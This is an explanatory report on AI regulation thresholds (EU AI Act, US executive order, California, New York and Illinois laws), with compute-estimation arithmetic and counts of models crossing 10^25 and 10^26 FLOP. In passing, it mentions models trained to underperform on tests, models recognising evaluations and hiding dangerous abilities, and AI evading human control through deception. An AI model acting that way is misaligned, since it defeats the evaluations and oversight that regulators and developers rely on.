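# Testing past AI capability thresholds against how later models behaved

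## What thresholds are for and what a test in hindsight can show

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have written rules that apply only to the most powerful AI models, which they usually identify with a threshold. A compute threshold triggers a rule when a developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train a model. A capability threshold triggers it when the model can do a stated dangerous thing, such as materially helping a novice make a biological weapon. The people who set these thresholds had to guess, because most of the models did not exist yet and most of the harms had not happened. Three years of models and incidents now make it possible to check those guesses.

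### Why a rule needs a line

Most AI models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Requiring every developer to test for weapons knowledge would cost small firms and universities a great deal and give the regulator more reports than anyone could read. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler (2024) point to older rules that deal with the same problem by setting a number. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a thorough study only if it does. With a set number, the regulator knows where to look and a company knows whether the duties apply to it, even though a platform does not suddenly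 become dangerous when it reaches 45 million users.

Legislators based thresholds on training compute because they wanted something that a developer could measure earlier and dispute less than the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the case against relying on such tests alone. Nobody can run them until the developer has built the model. Evaluators have no standard method, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the score. A developer can also train a model to score low. And a model that fails a test may still have the ability, if the testers did not find the right way to ask.

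### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. One chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

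For language models there is a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

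GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That much computation would take about 1,700 A100 chips a week at full rated speed. Chips rarely reach that speed, so in practice it would take perhaps twice as many. It is also about a thirtieth of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

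The formula doesn't specify what counts as training. The EU's legislators include fine-tuning (the later stages in which a developer refines the model) and the computation used to make artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first long run on a large body of text, because they argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. That simplification was reasonable in 2024 but no longer is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy goes wrong, because reinforcement learning (training the model further by rewarding good results) and the computation a finished model uses to work on an answer have both become more important. Whether a model crossed a threshold can therefore depend on which definition one applies.

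### Why legislators chose it

A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before a training run begins, so it can tell in advance whether the model will cross a compute threshold and can put security in place before there are weights to steal. Outsiders can check the figure too, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they note is optimistic, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels would not affect most universities and start-ups.

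Compute thresholds rely on a link between training compute and what a model can do. The evidence for that link comes from scaling laws, the regular relationship that researchers have found between training compute and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls quite smoothly as compute increases. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, but less smoothly. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Greater ability tends to go with greater risk, but risk also depends a lot on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well the rest of society can defend itself. Compute therefore predicts loss better than it predicts ability, and ability better than risk.

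*Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act entered into force. It also calls for the compute threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, and for benchmarks to supplement it.

### Proxy, capability and duty

Arguments about thresholds often confuse the proxy, the capability and the duty. A proxy threshold uses something easy to measure that tends to go along with danger: training compute, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue. A capability threshold uses the dangerous ability itself. The duty is what the developer must do once a model crosses the threshold, such as report it to the government, test it, secure it against theft, or pause.

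The AI Act contains all of these. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability line is odd because it moves with the best models and isn't tied to a particular danger. The proxy is a presumption in the same article that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, though a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The duties are to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

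The distinction matters for scoring because each part can fail without the others. Suppose a model above the threshold helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The proxy correctly flagged the model, so the fault lies with the testing or the safeguards. If a much smaller model that no regulator had examined gives the same help, the proxy failed. The harm from a mistake also depends on the duty. A false alarm means some paperwork for a developer if the duty is to notify, and possibly a year's lost work if the duty is to pause. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should attach only light, provisional duties to a crude proxy and reserve heavier ones for better measures.

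### Scope triggers and incident triggers

A scope trigger, such as the 10^25 FLOP line, is a condition that brings a model or developer under a rule. An incident trigger is a condition that makes an event reportable. The AI Act's incident trigger is the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3. The event must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.

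The scope trigger applies before the incident trigger, which skews the evidence. If a general-purpose model falls outside the systemic-risk rules, its developer has no duty under those rules to report what the model did, however bad it was. Official files will therefore contain the least information about the models that a threshold missed, and anyone looking for misses has to search press reports, court records and researchers' findings. The incident trigger can also miss dangerous capabilities, because it depends on outcomes. If a model gives correct instructions for making a poison and nobody follows them, no serious incident has occurred, even though the model has a dangerous capability.

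### A filter, not a measure of risk

How harshly to judge a compute threshold depends on what we think it is for. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Models below the threshold would be exempt from the special rules, while those above it would undergo capability tests and risk assessments. The results would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. If the tests show that an early precaution was unnecessary, the developer should be free to drop it.

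They were answering, among others, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a compute threshold to be written into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler accept much of her premise but dispute her conclusion, because a threshold used as a filter does not have to mitigate risk by itself.

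That reply is sound, but a filter can still fail. Dangerous models that fall below the threshold won't get a closer review. If many harmless models exceed it, the regulator may not have the staff to review any of them closely. The filter is also pointless if the closer review never happens.

The defence also depends on Heim and Koessler's forecast that improvements after pretraining would stay incremental, too small to bring a model up to the level of one trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual. The first part already looks less secure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although larger training runs still help. *Beyond Training* (2026) nevertheless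 treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that is necessary but not sufficient. It also notes that no existing regime imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses once it is running.

A fair test has to judge a compute threshold as a filter. It should give misses a lot of weight, and give false alarms little weight when crossing the threshold leads only to a report or a round of tests.

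### The questions of the test

The test takes five questions in order, since each needs the answer to the one before.

1. What did the people who set the threshold claim for it? Some meant that models above the line were probably dangerous, others only that such models deserved a look.
2. Which models crossed it, and when? A crossing is the first time a model meets the condition, whether or not anyone announced it.
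3. What happened afterwards? The answer has to include dangerous abilities that testers found as well as harm in the world, and the lead time between a crossing and the first related harm.
4. What did the threshold catch, and what did it miss? A miss is a harmful event or dangerous capability in a model that the threshold did not cover. A false alarm is a model that it did cover and that showed neither.
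5. Would another line have done better? The comparison is honest only if the rival line uses figures that people could have had at the time. Anyone can draw a perfect line through events that are already over.

Government agencies have some experience with reviews of this kind. In a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, every agency said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Improvement was more likely where the science behind a rule was changing, as it is for AI capability thresholds.

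### What hindsight cannot show

Suppose a company suspects that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so it adds safeguards before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have stopped one, the model may never have been much help, or nobody may have tried. The public record looks the same in each case, so an absence of harm is not enough to call a model a false alarm. The model must also lack the dangerous capability, which is hard for testers to establish. This is getting harder because models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and a dangerous ability may not show up in the test.

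Some incidents are also never disclosed. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that bad press after an incident gives developers a reason to obscure safety information. It also gives outside assessors a reason to soften what they write, because they need the developers' goodwill for future access. Any count of incidents is therefore a minimum. The count also partly reflects how candid each company is, so a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that does not.

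A test in hindsight is least informative about rare disasters, because a few years without one are only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of a catastrophe had been one in ten in each of the past three years, the probability of three years without one would still have been about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The thresholds may also have changed the behaviour being tested. A developer can plan a model to stay just under a threshold, or count its compute inventively. Outsiders can hardly distinguish that model from one whose developer never considered the rule.

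## Listing the legal thresholds and stating what each one claimed

A legal threshold is a rule, so it can't be true or false. To test one, we first have to restate it as a claim that later events could contradict. We can do this with five facts: the date, the number, what the number counts, the duty triggered by crossing it, and the reason the lawmakers gave.

Legislators set a law's threshold on one date, its duties take effect on another, and fines may only become possible a year after that. It is fair to judge the threshold by what people knew when it was set, and to judge the duties only by what happened after they took effect.

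Laws often don't give the reason for a threshold. The tester then has to infer the claim from the duty the threshold triggers, and should choose the weakest claim that would justify that duty. If the duty is to file a report, the implied claim is only that the government should know about models above the threshold. A duty to withhold a model implies the stronger claim that such models may well be dangerous.

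### The order that introduced 10^26

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models by dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards. Paul Scharre, who annotated the order for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), explained that people can easily train such safeguards away.

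Nobody can apply a definition like that to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also set numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department defined its own. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies training models above these thresholds had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm).

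The order also set a separate threshold for computing clusters. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Unlike the order's other two thresholds, this one is a speed. It corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Another provision, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, applied only if a developer used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and trained it on a cluster of that size.

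The general threshold amounts to the claim that, in October 2023, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might have had one of those dangerous abilities, so the government needed to know about it. This claim is weak enough that a harmless model above the threshold would hardly refute it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 attached much heavier duties to the same compute threshold. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI laws, defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

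Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. It would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

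Because of the bill's $100 million cost test, its effective compute threshold would have risen as chips improved. At the price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would buy roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations. At half that price, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26. The dollar figure would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, or more so, and that claim can also be checked. The bill never took effect, but we can still ask which models it would have covered.

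### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes the most explicit claim of any of these texts by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of rebutting that presumption on the developer, who can offer benchmark results or forecasts as evidence that the model is less advanced. Safeguards can't rebut it, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk, not removing it. The developer's duties apply while the Commission decides.

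A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would probably have been among the most advanced in 2023. A new model trained with the same amount in 2026 could be far behind the leading models. The Act's presumption about its rank would then be wrong, even if the model could do real damage. The scorer therefore has to assess the Act's claim about rank separately from whether the model is dangerous.

The Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output as examples. Another criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A harmful model below the threshold counts as a miss for the threshold but not necessarily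 for the Act, since the Commission may have designated it in time, so the threshold and the Act need separate scores.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in July that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, had postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus left the compute threshold at 10^25, as the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows.

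### An export rule that never took hold

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which set a threshold for export controls at 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the unpublished weights of a model above that threshold to most countries. The framework exempted published weights, as well as the unpublished weights of models less capable than the best model with published weights. This implied that the unpublished weights of the most advanced models would help America's rivals in ways that freely available models did not.

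In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, so there is no enforcement record to examine.

### Three states, one definition

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which has been in force since January 2026. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

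All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

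The legislature's findings make it unusually easy to turn SB 53 into a claim. The law targets risks from the "very most advanced" systems and spares smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislators added that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future" and might then need another law. The implied claim is that these models did not yet pose such a risk in September 2025. A catastrophic capability in a smaller model soon afterwards would count against it.

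New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition and revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. Their duties differ more. The amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. Illinois's engrossed bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets a 72-hour deadline and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

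### The texts side by side

| Text and date | Number | What it counts | Main duties | Reason given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data; clusters of 10^20 per second | Computing power used in training, not defined further | Report plans, security and test results | None for the numbers | Revoked January 2025 |
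| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | 10^25, as a presumption | Training, fine-tuning and non-public synthetic data | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Compute approximates capability | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047, passed August 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Training, with a separate line for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Future models could enable mass harm | Vetoed September 2024 |
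| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26, closed models only | Training, including fine-tuning | Licence to export weights | Keep advanced weights from rivals | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | Publish facts, report incidents; large developers also manage and assess risk | Track the frontier, spare smaller firms | In force since January 2026 |
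| New York RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with 72-hour reports and disclosure statements | Transparency about frontier risks | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with 72-hour reports and yearly audits | None for the number | First duties January 2027; audits from 2028 |

### What counts as training

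A developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a hypothetical model, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data with another model. The state laws expressly count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which gives 9 × 10^25, just below their threshold of 10^26. They don't mention synthetic data. The EU's method includes it, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Pretraining alone puts the model far above the EU threshold, but the model reaches 10^26 only if the synthetic data is counted.

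The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed on this point. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, so a model this close to a threshold belongs in an "uncertain" column.

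The American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. This difference would matter if a developer trained a model mostly in integer arithmetic.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities with little computation of its own, and the guidelines don't count the computation that went into the larger model. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, JD Supra reports, but the amended definition has no such provision. Distilled models are therefore an obvious place to look for capable models that the thresholds missed.

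The texts also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 8 × 10^25 to improve it. The EU's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute, which here is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so it would have a provider's duties. It would also have exceeded SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet its definition. On the most natural reading, it would not cover this company, because the company's own computation does not exceed 10^26 operations.

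### Models still in training

A threshold that applies only to finished models provides no warning during training. The EU requires developers to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. SB 1047 would have required precautions before training started. Executive Order 14110 required reports on "ongoing or planned" training, although its interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

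SB 53 has a similar problem. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If a partly trained model caused an incident at 4 × 10^25 operations, its developer could argue that no frontier model was involved and that it didn't have to report the incident.

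Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The EU's duties apply to providers that place a model on the market. The guidelines extend this to internal use that is essential for providing a service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that a laboratory uses only for research could fall outside that wording.

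The date of a crossing depends on these details. Lead time is best measured from the day the running total passed the threshold, but outsiders rarely know that day and usually have to use the release date, which makes the lead time look shorter than it was.

### Small developers with large models

The AI Act and Executive Order 14110 have no revenue test, so a start-up with a model above the threshold has the same duties as Google. SB 1047 had a test based on the cost of training, which would cover a start-up that had raised enough money.

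The revenue thresholds in the state laws don't count investment. A new laboratory that raised $2 billion, sold nothing for a year and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. It wouldn't have to publish a risk framework or summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk. In New York, it would also face no civil penalties for breaching its remaining duties, because those penalties apply only to large frontier developers. New York entirely exempts universities doing academic research.

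Under the state laws, "covered" is too coarse a label for scoring, because a small developer's model can fall under the incident-reporting rules but not the risk-management rules. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the compute threshold would have correctly included it, but the revenue test would have wrongly exempted it from risk management.

New York's first version defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models, with no revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the law with California's.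 Changing the test from spending to revenue moved the heavier duties away from well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

### Where the numbers came from

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 doesn't explain its general threshold of 10^26 operations or its biological threshold. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the general threshold. The drafters most likely wanted to exempt every existing general-purpose model and cover the next generation.

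Later drafters reused the 10^26 threshold. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) observed that SB 1047's threshold mirrored Biden's. The bill's findings do not justify the number, and *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by the bill's supporters, stressed instead how few developers would spend $100 million on a model. The California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 53 likewise connects the threshold to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. These reasons concern which developers can afford to comply and are not evidence that danger begins near 10^26.

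The order, SB 1047, the Diffusion Framework and the three state laws are therefore not six independent judgements in favour of 10^26. If that figure proves too high, all six share the same error. The cost, revenue and counting rules that drafters added to the later texts can be tested separately.

The EU explained its choice somewhat better. The Act's recitals justify using compute as a proxy but don't explain why the threshold is 10^25. In December 2023, however, the Commission said publicly that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It was meant to include the best models of the time, whereas the American threshold was set above them. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that tens of models were expected to pass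 it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

The best-documented threshold, 10^23 FLOP, carries the lightest duties. The Commission treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose, and so subject to basic documentation and copyright rules, if its developer used more than this amount of compute to train it. The Act's recitals had suggested a billion parameters as a guide, and the Commission converted this into compute using eight unnamed models of roughly that size, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft figure was 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest examples, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

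The Commission published its arithmetic, so anyone can see where the conversion goes wrong. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million is above it because its developer trained it on far more text. Nobody can check the 10^26 threshold in a similar way.

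## Counting which models crossed the compute lines

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing how much computation it had used to train the model, and most leading developers have kept their own figures secret since. Counts of which models crossed the compute lines therefore rely mostly on outside estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models.

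### Estimating compute from outside

The best method, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is to count the operations with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. It works if the developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens. It is easy to misuse on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, because N must then be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. It read about 15 trillion tokens:

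6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's compute is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a calculation using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

If the developer doesn't disclose a model's size, analysts can estimate its training compute by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's top speed and by the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Utilisation in large training runs is usually between 30 and 50 percent.

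Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, makes a good example. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of H100 time to train it. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 percent utilisation the sum is:

- 246 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 8.9 × 10^11 × 10^15 operations per second = 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed
- 8.9 × 10^26 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

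Utilisation of 30 percent gives 2.7 × 10^26, and 50 percent gives 4.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26, which would require 56 percent utilisation at that chip speed or some work in a faster number format. The chip-hours are uncertain because they rest on xAI's often vague public statements and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from its previous model. But Grok 4 would fall below 10^26 only if the chips had run at about 11 percent of their top speed or less, so it is fairly safe to say that it crossed that line.

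Estimating a model's training compute from its developer's whole stock of chips usually gives too high an answer. For example, Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

When even the chips are unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores as a last resort. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known compute and finds the amount of compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Its researchers tested the method on several models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to matter near a threshold. They estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B when the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, so the model would have been wrongly counted as crossing the line.

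A worse problem for testing thresholds is that this method infers compute from ability, so it tends to overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model. This makes compute look like a better guide to ability than it is. Epoch's documentation advises leaving these estimates out of any analysis of how compute relates to benchmark scores, and the advice also applies to scoring thresholds.

The database also gives each estimate a confidence label. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure of 2.1 × 10^25 comes from second-hand reports about its chips and training time. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26.

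### Models above 10^25

GPT-4 was probably the first model to cross 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has said that its threshold covered GPT-4, and no earlier model on Epoch AI's list has a higher compute estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4 nine months before the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act, so a model had probably crossed the threshold before it was set.

The mid-2025 list contains 33 models from 12 developers. Its compilers checked the releases of companies with enough chips, the top of the benchmark rankings, and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. They believe another 22 models fall below 10^25 but could not rule out that some exceed it.

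Only nine of the 33 estimates are labeled "high-precision", and eight models have no estimate. Epoch included one of the eight, OpenAI's o3, because OpenAI had enough chips for a training run above the threshold and o3 was probably built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. Twelve models have estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so the benchmark method's average error could put them below the threshold, although some of these estimates come from better methods.

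Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model from the start-up Inflection, shows how much judgement goes into such a list. Inflection reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because Inflection had reported that amount for the model's predecessor, which Inflection-2.5 outperformed.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in data from 30 December 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) put the number at about 30 in April 2025. No comparable public count appears to exist for late 2026. If the pace of early 2025 had continued, the total would now be about 70, but part of that early growth may have come from Epoch finding older models rather than from new releases.

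### The first models above 10^26

Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 in the same data from 30 December 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before any known model had crossed its general threshold. xAI released Grok-3 the following month, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in the database above 10^26, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26.

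Grok-3 probably crossed the 10^26 threshold earlier, while the order was still in force. xAI trained it on about 100,000 H100s, which at 40 percent utilisation would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 after 29 days. If pretraining lasted about three months, Grok-3 crossed the threshold no later than December 2024. The order covered ongoing and planned training, so xAI may well have owed the government a report on the model, even though public records date it to after the revocation.

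It is less clear which models crossed 10^26 after Grok-3. Kumar and Manning counted two models above that threshold in April 2025, and the second was most likely OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5. xAI seems to have paid about $490 million for 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, and at that price $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

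Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is on the list at 1.5 × 10^26, but this estimate is speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That leaves two fairly firm crossings by the end of 2025 (Grok-3 and Grok 4) and two doubtful ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

### The biology threshold

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and one model, xTrimoPGLM, had crossed it before Biden signed the order. The Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University described this protein model in mid-2023. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. The order's reporting rule was unlikely to have much effect on xTrimoPGLM because it was trained in China.

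The clearest crossing came in June 2024, while the order was in force, when the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model that generates new proteins. Training the largest version took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the threshold of 10^23. The company released only the smallest version for public download, which has 1.4 billion parameters and took far less than 10^23 FLOP to train. If the company filed a report on the largest version, the report isn't public.

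Evo 2 followed in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities. Drug Discovery News reports that they trained it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Evo 2 reads one nucleotide at a time and its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

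That is 22 times the threshold. The developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, according to AIwire's *Cracking Biology’s Code With Evo 2, an AI Trained on 100K Species* (2025). By then no federal rule required them to report the model or its safeguards to the government.

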